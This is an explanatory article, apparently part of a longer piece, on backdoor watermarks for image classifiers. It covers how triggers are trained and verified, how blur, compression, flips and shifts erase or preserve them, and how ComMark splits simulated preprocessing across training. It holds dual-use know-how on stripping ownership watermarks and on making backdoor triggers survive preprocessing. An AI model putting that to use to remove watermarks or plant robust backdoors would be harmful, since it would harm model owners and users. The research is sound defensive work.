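# Training Backdoor Watermarks with Simulated Image Preprocessing to Make Them Persist without False Activation

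## What a backdoor watermark is and why preprocessing matters

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes. A backdoor watermark is a response that the classifier's owner trains into it as evidence of ownership. The owner chooses a secret change to an image, called the trigger, and trains the model to assign any image with the trigger to one class, the target label. The model classifies other images as usual. An owner who suspects that an online service runs a stolen copy can send it images with the trigger and count how often it returns the target label. The name comes from security research, where a backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in somebody else's model.

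A backdoor watermark can provide evidence that a model was copied only if the trigger is still recognisable when it reaches the copy. Whoever runs the copy can blur, recolour or compress every incoming image first, which may spoil the trigger. Applying the same kinds of operation to images during training can teach the model to respond despite them, but the model may also learn to treat blur or compression as the trigger.

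### Training the response and testing for it

Adding the watermark requires little more than extra training data. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. The owner takes ordinary images with their correct labels, creates a second set of watermark samples that contain the trigger and have the target label, and trains one model on both sets together. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels, and because the trigger predicts the target label so well, the model comes to rely on it.

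In their own experiment, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They put a five-by-five-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images, about 500, and gave them all the same target label. The trained network classified 79.47% of ordinary test images correctly, about the same as a network without the watermark. It gave the target label to 90.39% of the test images that carried the square.

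Those two percentages correspond to the two formal requirements. Write $M$ for the unmarked model, $M_w$ for the watermarked one, and $E$ for a set of ordinary test images. The function $\delta$ equals 1 when its two arguments agree and 0 when they do not. The first requirement is

$$1-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\delta\big(M(x),\,M_w(x)\big)\le \Delta_1 .$$

The left side is the share of ordinary images on which the two models disagree, and $\Delta_1$ is a small allowance. Read literally, this is stricter than equal accuracy, because two models can make equally many mistakes on different images. Most researchers settle for the looser version and report how much accuracy the watermark costs. The second requirement concerns a test set $E^T$ of watermark samples $x$, each with its target label $y$:

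$$1-\frac{1}{|E^T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E^T}\delta\big(M_w(x),\,y\big)\le \Delta_2 .$$

Here the left side is the share of watermark samples that do not get the target label. The share that do get it is the watermark success rate, known as the attack success rate in studies of malicious backdoors.

An ownership test estimates this rate on the suspect model. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a watermarking scheme trained with simulated preprocessing, describes the usual procedure. The owner sends the model reserved watermark samples, records the predicted classes, and claims the model if the success rate exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. Researchers call this black-box verification because the owner sees only the model's predictions, not its parameters. The alternative is to read a watermark from the parameters, but a thief has no reason to grant that access.

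An unmarked model will also sometimes give the target label, so a watermark's success rate needs to be compared with that baseline. When Yang and colleagues sent their watermark samples to unmarked models, the models gave the target label 9.48% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their watermarked models gave it 100% of the time on both. The trigger in that scheme is a mild compression that hardly alters the image, so an unmarked model presumably recognises what the image shows. If the CIFAR-10 test images cover all ten classes evenly, about a tenth of them already belong to the target class, which would account for most of the 9.48%.

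### Early triggers and later additions

The first trigger sets consisted of images unrelated to the classifier's task. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used 100 abstract images and randomly assigned each a class, such as "automobile", that the model had to output. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tied a single target label to ordinary images with added text or noise, and also tried images from an unrelated domain.

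Both approaches met the two requirements easily. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without it, while the share of trigger images classified as intended rose from 7% to 100%. On CIFAR-100, the watermark lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Molloy and colleagues reported that they could verify every remotely deployed model they tested.

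An abstract image is a trigger as a whole, and the model can simply memorise a hundred of them. Text or noise, however, is a pattern that the owner can lay over any image, so every watermark sample has a counterpart, the same image without the pattern. The model has to tell the two apart, even after both have gone through the same blur or compression.

A high success rate on a set of images is weak evidence if the owner could have put the set together afterwards, since anyone can query a model, record its answers and present them as labels chosen long ago. In 2018, Adi and colleagues addressed this by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to each trigger image and its label before any test, for example on a time-stamped public ledger. The commitment hides the image and label, and the owner cannot change it later.

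Black-box schemes from 2025 and 2026 build on that idea. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, generate 50 trigger inputs and their random labels from one secret key. Before releasing the model, the owner can time-stamp a hash of the key, a short digest from which nobody can recover the key. The ownership test needs only the predicted class for each query, not confidence scores. Their classifiers represent each class by one very long vector, but the test would work for any classifier. In *ChainMarks*, by Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), the owner makes each trigger input by hashing the previous one, starting from a secret key, and takes the target labels from the digits of their digital signature. A forger could use optimisation to find inputs that produce the labels they want, but those inputs would also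 have to form a hash chain, and optimisation cannot work backwards through a hash function.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) goes further by adding a separate circuit that overrides the classifier's answer when an input has a valid digital signature. Its proof of persistence covers any change to the classifier but assumes the circuit stays in place, and a thief who holds the whole model could remove it.

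These additions make it harder to dispute who chose the trigger and when, but they do not by themselves protect the trigger from a server that alters each image on arrival. Choi and colleagues therefore list both input preprocessing and changes to the model itself among the attacks a watermark has to withstand.

### Who controls the images

In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, the owner can query the suspect model only through an interface that the suspect controls. The suspect may crop, scale, rotate or compress the owner's test images before the model processes them. The owner receives a class label but cannot tell what was done to the images. The suspect also has the advantage of choosing an operation after the model is released, whereas the owner had to settle the watermark before release without knowing which operation the suspect would use.

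Preprocessing is also easy for a thief, who just adds a few lines of code in front of the stolen model and leaves its parameters unchanged. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and test of watermarks for image classifiers, sorts attacks on watermarks into input preprocessing, model modification, and extraction, in which the thief trains a new model on the old one's answers. Some forms of modification need correctly labelled images, and extraction needs images to query with, but *SoK* lists no data requirement for preprocessing.

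A stolen classifier is worth running only if it classifies well, and Lukas and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the copy's accuracy stays close to the original's. The suspect usually cannot tell the owner's test queries from customers' queries, at least if the trigger is hard to see, so they must preprocess all images the same way. Heavy blur would wipe out most triggers, but it would also make the service useless. A watermark therefore only has to survive distortions mild enough for customers to tolerate. Within that limit, how much an operation damages a trigger depends on both.

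Much preprocessing has no hostile purpose. Phones sharpen and recolour photographs, messaging services compress them, and nearly every classifier resizes its inputs to a fixed shape. An owner's watermark test can therefore fail even if the suspect never thought about watermarks. More importantly, the model routinely receives blurred, resized and compressed images without the trigger, many of them from the owner's customers.

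### False activation and false ownership matches

A watermark can produce two kinds of false positive. One is false activation, in which a watermarked model assigns the target label to an untriggered image of another class. This harms users, who get a wrong answer. If a traffic-sign classifier had learned to treat compression as its trigger, it could label a heavily compressed photograph of a stop sign as whatever sign the owner had chosen as the target. False activation can also hurt the owner. Yang and colleagues consider an adversary who looks for a processing operation that triggers the response, then presents the processed images as their own watermark samples. The owner and the adversary can then both make the model respond, which leads to a dispute over who owns it.

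A false ownership match occurs when a model that never had the watermark passes the ownership test, so an independent developer is wrongly accused of theft. Lukas and colleagues use the term *integrity* for protection against this, and require that models trained without access to the owner's model show no watermark. *DeepTracer* (2025) defines a similar requirement, uniqueness, in two parts. An unmarked model should have almost no chance of passing with the owner's trigger set, and the watermarked model should have almost no chance of passing with a trigger set made from a different pattern. Only the first part rules out a false ownership match. The second is closer to preventing false activation, since it is violated when the watermarked model responds to patterns the owner never chose.

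False positives are easy to keep rare when the accuser is honest. Poursiami and colleagues ran 36,000 tests on each of four datasets, using unmarked models and watermarked models queried with unrelated keys, so every test should have failed. With the threshold set for an error rate of at most 1%, between 0.28% and 0.97% of the tests passed, in line with the calculated rates. Because the labels are random, each query matches by chance with probability $1/C$ for $C$ classes, regardless of what the suspect model tends to predict. The chance of a match can be higher for a watermark with a single target label. For example, if the target label is "frog" and an unmarked model tends to call badly blurred images "frog", it will match many blurred watermark samples even though it wasn't stolen. The owner should therefore measure the chance rate on unmarked models under the same preprocessing.

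A dishonest accuser is harder to stop. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that an accuser can use adversarial examples, inputs with small calculated changes that cause misclassification, as false evidence against models that nobody stole. These examples often transfer, meaning they also mislead models the accuser has never seen. Adi and colleagues (2018) assume in their security argument that an accuser cannot predict an unknown model's mistakes, but transferable adversarial examples make such predictions possible. Registering evidence early does not prevent the attack. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers misleading samples with a trusted third party, with a time stamp, and waits for an independently developed model to appear. It concerns fingerprints, which test a model's existing behaviour without training anything into it.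 *SWAP* (2025) defines the same false claim for soft prompts, small learned inputs that adapt a larger image model to a task.

The two errors also need different remedies. Training can raise or lower false activation in the owner's model and its copies, but it cannot change the outputs of an independently developed model. False ownership matches depend on the choice of trigger, labels and threshold, and on the rules for registering them. A low rate of one error is not evidence of a low rate of the other. For example, a watermarked model could give the target label to every blurred image, and testing unmarked models would not detect this.

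Simulating preprocessing during training therefore matters mainly for false activation and for whether the trigger survives. The two formal requirements cover neither if their test sets contain only unprocessed images. Let $x$ be an image of a cat, $t(x)$ the same image with the trigger, and $A$ an operation such as blurring. For every $A$ that a usable service might apply, the owner wants the model to give the target label to $A(t(x))$ and to keep answering "cat" for $A(x)$. These two inputs differ only in what $A$ has left of the trigger.

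## How common image operations alter a trigger

An operation $A$ can defeat a trigger by erasing it, so that $A(t(x))$ and $A(x)$ are the same image or nearly the same. Training cannot fix this, because a model produces the same output for identical inputs. $A$ can also move the trigger or change its appearance, so that a model trained only on the original form no longer responds to it. Training on altered triggers can fix that. The effect of each common operation therefore depends on which information it destroys and which it only rearranges.

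### Blur, noise and rounding

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has one grid each for red, green and blue. Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}G(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v),\qquad G(u,v)\propto e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

The weights $G$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ sets how widely they spread. Averaging flattens rapid changes more than gradual ones. A striped pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps roughly $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$ of its strength. With $\sigma=1$, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep about 1%, while those that repeat every eight keep 73%. Blur therefore nearly erases a trigger made of single-pixel detail but only softens the edges of a solid square.

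Additive Gaussian noise draws a random number for each pixel and adds it:

$$x'(i,j)=\mathrm{clip}\big(x(i,j)+n(i,j)\big),\qquad n(i,j)\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Noise can hide a faint trigger at any single pixel and still leave it detectable across the image. Suppose the trigger shifts each of $N$ pixels up or down by $a$. A detector that knows the pattern can average over all of them, so the trigger stands out from the noise by $a\sqrt N/\sigma$ standard deviations. For $a=6$ and $\sigma=10$, this is about 1.5 with six pixels and 19 with the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. A neural network is not an ideal detector, but the calculation suggests that noise hides small, faint triggers most easily.

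Rounding of pixel values, or quantisation, reduces the number of grey levels. In the version that Lukas and colleagues tested, $b$ bits give $2^b$ equal intervals, and every pixel moves to the middle of its interval. With interval width $w=256/2^b$,

$$x'(i,j)=w\left(\left\lfloor \frac{x(i,j)}{w}\right\rfloor+\tfrac12\right).$$

The table below shows the effect of all three operations on a row of six grey pixels. The fine trigger alternately adds and subtracts 6, and the patch raises three pixels to 230. The blur uses the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, with the row mirrored at its ends. The noise values are −9, +11, +4, +13, −14 and −2, and the rounding uses three bits.

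| Operation | Plain row | With a fine trigger | With a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 110 110 110 110 110 | 116 104 116 104 116 104 | 110 110 110 230 230 230 |
| Blur | 110 110 110 110 110 110 | 110 110 110 110 110 110 | 110 110 140 200 230 230 |
| Noise | 101 121 114 123 96 108 | 107 115 120 117 102 102 | 101 121 114 243 216 228 |
| Rounding | 112 112 112 112 112 112 | 112 112 112 112 112 112 | 112 112 112 240 240 240 |

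Blur and rounding make the row with the fine trigger identical to the plain row, so a model has no trigger left to learn. Noise makes the alternating pattern unrecognisable in six pixels, while the patch remains recognisable after all three operations.

Rounding erases a trigger less reliably than the table suggests. If the plain row had been 98 instead of 110, the fine trigger would have alternated between 104 and 92. These values lie on either side of an interval boundary, so rounding would have turned them into 112 and 80, increasing the gap between neighbours from 12 to 32. Averaged over all grey values, such increases exactly offset the losses. Rounding can therefore erase a faint trigger in a flat area, such as a clear sky, but leave much of it where the image has texture.

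### Palettes and lossy compression

Reducing the colour palette also rounds, but it treats the three colour values of a pixel together. The algorithm first chooses a small set $P$ of colours, for example by grouping the image's pixels into clusters and taking the average of each, then replaces every pixel with the nearest colour in the set:

$$x'(i,j)=\arg\min_{c\in P}\lVert x(i,j)-c\rVert .$$

Reducing an image to a limited palette merges similar shades, so a trigger that consists of a slight tint can vanish. A small patch in an unusual colour is also at some risk, because a colour found in only a few pixels may be left out of the palette and replaced with the nearest one in it. A black or white patch is at less risk because the rest of the picture usually contains similar colours.

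JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP discard information to make files smaller. All three convert the image with some transform $T$ into coefficients that describe coarse and fine detail, and then round those instead of the pixels:

$$x'=T^{-1}\!\left(q\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{T(x)}{q}\right)\right).$$

The step size $q$ is usually larger for coefficients that encode fine detail, which people hardly notice. Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. JPEG transforms each block of eight by eight pixels separately. JPEG2000 splits a larger area into a coarse version and successive layers of detail. WebP predicts each block from neighbours already coded and transforms only the prediction error. JPEG and WebP also commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which harms any trigger that relies on fine colour differences.

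Designers of hidden triggers tend to put them in the parts of an image that compression damages most. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that many invisible triggers rely on faint high-frequency components, meaning changes from one pixel to the next. Filtering those components out of test images with the trigger sharply reduced the success rate. They focus on attackers whose doctored training images are compressed before training, but the filtering test applies equally to an owner's queries.

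*Checkerboard* (2026) shows the dependence on frequency clearly because it tests finer and coarser versions of its trigger. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the success rate of a one-pixel checkerboard below 1%, however strong the pattern was at test time. A lower-frequency checkerboard remained effective at the milder settings. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which tests a method for detecting images with triggers, the trigger of an attack called BadEncoder apparently began to fail only under very heavy compression, at quality 20.

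An owner who wants an invisible trigger will tend to hide it in image detail that common file formats discard. Training with simulated compression can teach the model to respond to whatever remains of the trigger, but if almost nothing remains, the owner needs a different one.

### Brightness and position

A brightness change multiplies every pixel by a constant $c$ and clips the result, $x'(i,j)=\mathrm{clip}(c\,x(i,j))$. It can destroy a trigger only in very bright areas, where clipping can set several different values to 255. Elsewhere, dividing by $c$ would undo the change apart from small rounding errors. The trigger there is scaled along with the rest of the image, so darkening makes a faint trigger fainter.

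Scaling, rotation and shifts move pixels. They are all cases of an affine transformation, which sends the pixel at $(i,j)$ to

$$\begin{bmatrix} i'\\ j'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix} a_{11}&a_{12}&b_1\\ a_{21}&a_{22}&b_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} i\\ j\\ 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a shift, the $b$ values give the distance and the $a$ values form the identity matrix. For scaling by $s$, $a_{11}=a_{22}=s$ and the other entries are zero. For rotation by an angle $\theta$, $a_{11}=a_{22}=\cos\theta$ and $a_{21}=-a_{12}=\sin\theta$. The new positions usually fall between grid points, so the software interpolates, which slightly blurs the image. Cropping keeps a rectangular window, which is often scaled back to the original size. It removes a trigger outside the window and shifts or enlarges one inside it.

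A left-right flip removes no information from an image, since a second flip restores the original. If a trigger fails after a flip, the model did not learn to recognize the flipped version.

### Why a patch can survive noise and fail after a flip

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, showed how large that effect can be. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with backdoors whose target label was "deer". The three triggers were a 3×3-pixel black-and-white square in a corner, the same square at 20% opacity, and a faint symmetrical pattern. They then applied one operation at a time to all test images. The results below are for ResNet-34, a common network design, and the last column is for the model with the solid square.

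| Operation on test images | Solid square | Faint square | Symmetrical pattern | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 94.1% |
| Left-right flip | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels, pad at random | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 20 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 36.4% |
| Brightness change up to 40% | 100% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

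The success rates exclude images of deer, so a trigger that fails completely has a success rate near zero rather than near 10%. On VGG-19, a second network design, the flip cut the solid square's success rate from 100% to 1.1%.

The first two operations matter because they move the trigger. The flip moves the square to the opposite corner, where it never appeared in training. In a separate test with a black-and-grey square, the researchers moved only the trigger, and a shift of two or three pixels cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. The symmetrical pattern still worked after the flip because its mirror image is identical, but it failed when shrinking and padding moved it.

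The training procedure helps explain why the model was so sensitive to the trigger's position. The researchers randomly shifted each training image by up to four pixels, a standard way to teach a classifier to recognise off-centre objects, and then added the trigger. The training images therefore showed animals and vehicles in many positions but the square in only one. The researchers' analysis of which pixels influenced the output fits this explanation. In an unaltered image with the trigger, those pixels lay mostly in the square, but after shrinking and padding they lay mostly on the object, as if the square were absent.

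The researchers also tested a trigger that covers the whole image. It was a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern, computed from a trained model, that causes misclassification on many different images. On ResNet-34, its success rate fell from 100% to 0.7% after a flip and to 6.2% after shrinking and padding. When they included random flips and shrinking in training, the solid square's success rate stayed at 100% under both.

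Noise and brightness changes alter the trigger's appearance but not its position. Pixel values in the solid square jump from 0 to 255, so noise with a standard deviation of 20 is minor by comparison. Even at 20% opacity, the jump is about 51. Objects in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels across, depend on much subtler differences, so the same noise ruined ordinary accuracy. Changes in appearance can matter when they reduce the trigger's contrast, however. In the test with the black-and-grey square, a darker grey lowered the success rate steeply, while a lighter one made no difference.

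The 100% success rate under heavy noise may partly reflect false activation rather than recognition of the square. The model mislabeled nearly two thirds of the noisy images without the trigger, and the published results don't include how many of those it labeled "deer". False activation can't explain the whole rate, because the model still classified over a third of the noisy images correctly without the trigger but labeled all of them "deer" with it.

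No thief could afford that much noise anyway, whereas the flip cost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

### Early tests on ownership watermarks

Those backdoors were malicious, but Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes in 2021, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. Seven of their attacks were forms of preprocessing: noise, flipping, smoothing, JPEG compression, two ways of rounding pixel values, and reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They counted a watermark as removed if its success rate fell below a threshold derived from unmarked models and the model's ordinary accuracy dropped by no more than five percentage points.

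By that standard, preprocessing often lowered the success rate but seldom removed the watermark. On CIFAR-10, smoothing and reconstruction defeated two of the image-based schemes, the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues and the noise trigger of Zhang, Molloy and colleagues. On ImageNet, smoothing defeated neither, and the researchers did not run reconstruction there because they knew of no autoencoder that was good enough. Two other schemes failed in the preprocessing category for reasons unrelated to images. One failed because every attack in the category also reordered the model's internal units. The other failed because the thief first had to train a copy of the model, which already removed the watermark.

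Part of the difference between the two datasets comes from the thresholds. Unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave the target label to images with the noise trigger so often that the threshold had to be 48.67%, compared with 2.29% on ImageNet. The result of a robustness test can therefore depend on the chance rate as much as on the image operation. A noise watermark whose success rate dropped to 40% would count as removed on CIFAR-10 but clearly present on ImageNet.

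The operations were also gentler, or at least less varied, than they appear from the list. The Gaussian smoothing used a $\sigma$ of 0.1 to 0.3. If that is measured in pixels, even the strongest setting leaves about 98% of the weight on the central pixel, so it barely blurs the image. The mean and median filters, three pixels wide, were much stronger. Flipping was the only operation that moved the trigger, and the models' standard training already included horizontal flips. The study included no shifts, rotations or scaling of test images, the kind of operation that had badly damaged the square.

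Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, had concentrated on those operations. They argue that watermark samples are less robust than normal ones because the model has to memorise a label for each that contradicts what the image shows. They reason that such a memory is fragile, whereas the whole content of the image supports the correct label. A suitable operation should therefore break the watermark and leave ordinary classification mostly intact.

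Their procedure enlarges a CIFAR image from 32 to 160 pixels across and applies a median filter along randomly chosen rows and columns. It then applies random affine and elastic distortions (elastic ones are small local warps) and shrinks the image back. Each distortion can move a pixel at most 15 places horizontally and 15 vertically in the enlarged image, or three in the original. They tested 100 watermark samples of each of four types: a patch, the word "TEXT", unrelated images, and normal images with a slight adversarial perturbation. For comparison, they used other researchers' preprocessing methods, raising the settings until ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 70%. All watermarks began at 100%.

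| Operation (CIFAR-10) | Patch | "TEXT" | Unrelated images | Perturbation | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding of pixel values | 100% | 89% | 11% | 36% | 45–48% |
| JPEG-based method | 100% | 97% | 11% | 34% | 61–67% |
| Blur | 98% | 6% | 15% | 46% | 54–66% |
| Rescaling and displacement only | 11% | 11% | 6% | 46% | 83–86% |
| Full procedure | 9% | 11% | 6% | 43% | 82–85% |

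The thresholds were 60% for the perturbation type and 20% for the others, so displacement alone removed all four. The watermark figures are the lowest of five runs, while the ordinary accuracies are averages. This makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it was on a typical run, but Guo and colleagues say they reached the same conclusion using average watermark figures.

The results support a narrower claim than the one the researchers make. Watermark samples were less robust than normal images when pixels moved. When pixels changed value but not position, the patch was far more robust than the images that carried it, and still worked 98% to 100% of the time after rounding, compression or blur had ruined ordinary classification. The model's memory of the trigger is fragile only to changes missing from its training, which for a patch at a fixed location mainly means changes in position.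 Unrelated images used as triggers failed under every operation, because the model had memorised the hundred or so pictures one by one and had no compact pattern to recognise.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. The full preprocessing procedure alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 10 percentage points, too much for a successful attack by Lukas and colleagues' standard. Guo and colleagues recovered most of the loss by briefly retraining the stolen model on processed images, labelled with the model's own answers. This left accuracy 2 to 3 points below the original when those images resembled the training data, and 4 to 5 points below when they came from another dataset. Retraining takes the thief more work than preprocessing alone but still requires no labelled data.

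### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests confirm that different triggers fail under different operations. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) applied JPEG compression at 75% quality, a three-pixel blur and random affine transformations to several backdoors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Transforming the images lowered the success rate of a patch trigger. Two other attacks, SIG and FLIP, withstood most of the operations but not compression. SIG overlays the image with faint stripes several pixels wide, so its failure shows that compression can remove low-contrast patterns as well as high-frequency ones. A weak coefficient rounds to zero at any frequency if the quantization step is large enough.

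The paper's own attack kept a success rate of nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 under all of these operations. Its trigger is a prominent visual feature that already occurs in the training data. On a coloured variant of CIFAR-10, for example, the trigger was a border around the image, because many of the images had one. Such a trigger survives preprocessing well but makes a poor watermark, because an owner's customers would also submit bordered images, and the model would presumably give them the target label.

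In the broadest recent comparison of watermarks, Yang and colleagues tested seven schemes against eleven preprocessing operations on CIFAR-10. Each of the six earlier schemes resisted only some of the operations. The noise trigger of Zhang, Molloy and colleagues withstood cropping and rotation but failed under added Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, almost the reverse of the corner square. This is probably because the model had learned to respond to graininess in general, which looks much the same after rotation. Compression smooths the grain away, and added noise changes its statistics. If so, the model might also respond to grainy photographs that never had the trigger.

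Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their watermark without the simulated preprocessing. Its trigger, the mild compression described earlier, affects the whole image evenly, so it has no specific position that an operation could change. On CIFAR-10 the watermark success rate stayed at 98% or more after cropping, rotation, scaling, noise, rounding and palette reduction, and at 92.68% after a brightness change. Blur lowered it to 83.19%, JPEG2000 to 82.59% and WebP to 55.79%.

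The pattern makes sense because the trigger consists of missing fine detail. Blur and a second round of compression remove fine detail from every image, with or without the trigger, so $A(t(x))$ and $A(x)$ become more alike. WebP was the most damaging operation on all four datasets. The rate was still 88.35% on traffic signs, but only 69.05% on the face dataset VGGFace and 58.26% on CIFAR-100.

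## How training is split across simulated operations

Yang and colleagues published ComMark in December 2025 and revised it for the multimedia conference ICMR 2026. The full version adds processed copies of the training images, simulating ten operations but applying only one to each copy. In every epoch, or pass through the training data, it draws a new random sample of images and divides them among the ten operations.

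### One epoch, step by step

Before training, the owner turns a random share of the training images into watermark samples, which form the set $D_w$. The remaining images form the untriggered set $D_p$, so the model never trains on the same image both with and without the trigger.

Each epoch then goes as follows:

1. Draw a share $p$ of the images in $D_p$ at random, without repeats, and the same share of $D_w$. Call the two draws $D_p'$ and $D_w'$.
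2. Divide each draw into $k$ parts, one per operation. Image number $j$ goes into part $i$ if dividing $j$ by $k$ leaves the remainder $i$.
3. Apply operation $A_i$ to copies of the images in part $i$ of both draws.
4. Keep every label. A blurred cat without the trigger is still "cat", and a blurred watermark sample still has the target label.
5. Pool the processed copies into a set $D_a$ and train on $D_p$, $D_w$ and $D_a$ together.

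In symbols, the processed set is

$$D_a=\bigcup_{i=0}^{k-1}\Big(A_i\{x_j\in D_p' : j\equiv i\ (\mathrm{mod}\ k)\}\ \cup\ A_i\{x_j\in D_w' : j\equiv i\ (\mathrm{mod}\ k)\}\Big).$$

With $k=10$, operation 3 gets images 3, 13, 23 and so on. The parts never overlap, and their sizes differ by at most one image.

The ten operations are cropping, rotation, scaling, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, brightness change, rounding of pixel values, palette reduction, JPEG2000 and WebP. Plain JPEG is missing, presumably because ComMark's trigger is a mild JPEG-style compression. Training applies every operation to images with the trigger and images without it, so that the model does not learn to predict the target label from blur alone, for example.

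The effect of the remainder rule depends on what $j$ counts. If $j$ is an image's position in the random sample drawn for each epoch, the image's operation varies randomly between epochs. If $j$ is the image's fixed index in the full dataset, image 17 always gets operation 7 and none of the other nine. Yang and colleagues do not specify which. The first reading fits better with drawing a new random sample every epoch, and the calculations below assume it.

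### The numbers for CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues turn 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into watermark samples, which gives 5,000 images with the trigger and 45,000 without. With $p=0.5$, each epoch draws 2,500 watermark samples and 22,500 untriggered images. Each of the ten operations gets 250 of the watermark samples and 2,250 of the untriggered images, and the epoch grows from 50,000 images to 75,000.

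Training lasts 100 epochs. In each epoch, an image has a one-in-two chance of being selected and, if selected, a one-in-ten chance of undergoing a particular operation, so it undergoes that operation five times on average. The probability that an image never undergoes a given operation is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, which is about 300 of the 50,000 images.

Most of the learning probably happens early, because Yang and colleagues cut the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, to a tenth every 30 epochs. In the first 30 epochs, an image undergoes a given operation only 1.5 times on average, and about one image in five never undergoes it. This should do little harm, because the model can learn how blur changes pictures and the trigger without training on a blurred version of every photograph. Those 30 epochs include 75,000 blurred images, 7,500 of them with the trigger.

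The split also helps explain the choice of 10%. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the share of watermark samples made the watermark much more persistent under preprocessing and gradually lowered ordinary accuracy, but hardly changed false activation. A share that is ample for teaching the trigger in its original form can leave few samples for each of the ten operations. At 1%, the share Huang and colleagues used for their corner square, each operation would get only 25 watermark samples per epoch instead of 250, while its untriggered images would increase only from 2,250 to 2,475.

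The value $p=0.5$ is itself an interpretation. Yang and colleagues write that "each epoch includes 50% adversarially processed samples", which has at least three possible meanings:

| Meaning of "50%" | Processed images per epoch | Size of epoch | Images per operation | Average meetings with one operation in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add copies of half the images ($p=0.5$) | 25,000 | 75,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
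| Half of the enlarged epoch consists of copies ($p=1$) | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Process half the images in place | 25,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5 |

The last reading conflicts with the paper's formulas, which keep the original sets whole and add the processed set to them. The other two readings fit the formulas but differ by a factor of two in how much training the model gets on each operation. This difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the results or compare how much compute training takes.

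### What splitting saves

If the drawn images are split across the operations, an epoch has $n(1+p)$ images for $n$ training images, however many operations the owner simulates. If every drawn image went through all $k$ operations, the epoch would have $n(1+kp)$ images. For CIFAR-10, that is 300,000 instead of 75,000. Putting all 50,000 training images through all ten operations would increase the epoch to 550,000 images.

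Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. Lukas and colleagues needed about 100 hours on one graphics processor to train a standard classifier on ImageNet, which cost $43 at 2021 cloud prices. Processed copies of half the images would add about 50 hours and $21.50, while ten copies of every image would add 1,000 hours and $430. These estimates exclude the time needed to blur or compress the images. Even $430 is a small sum for a company, so at this scale saving time is a better reason to split than saving money.

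Splitting also keeps distorted images in the minority. They make up a third of each epoch when $p=0.5$. If every image instead had ten distorted copies, those copies would make up ten elevenths, and the model would train mostly on images unlike those its users normally send.

Splitting the training data gives each operation fewer examples. If an owner simulated 20 operations instead of ten, an epoch would stay the same size, but each operation would get 125 watermark samples and 1,125 untriggered images. Each operation also gets fewer images per class when a dataset of the same size has more classes. On CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images, ten operations leave each one with about 22 untriggered images per class in an epoch. And because each copy goes through only one operation, the model isn't deliberately trained on combinations, such as a photograph that has been cropped, brightened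 and then compressed.

### Why the operations need no gradient

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, which measures how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For a processed watermark sample with target label $y_t$, that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(A(t(x))),\,y_t\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its error on one image. The input $A(t(x))$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the calculation treats it as a fixed picture. $A$ can therefore be any program that turns one image into another, including an ordinary WebP encoder.

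This convenience disappears if training also shapes the trigger. Suppose that a second network with parameters $\varphi$ adds the trigger, so that the classifier gets $x'=A(t_\varphi(x))$. To improve $\varphi$, training has to trace the error back through the operation:

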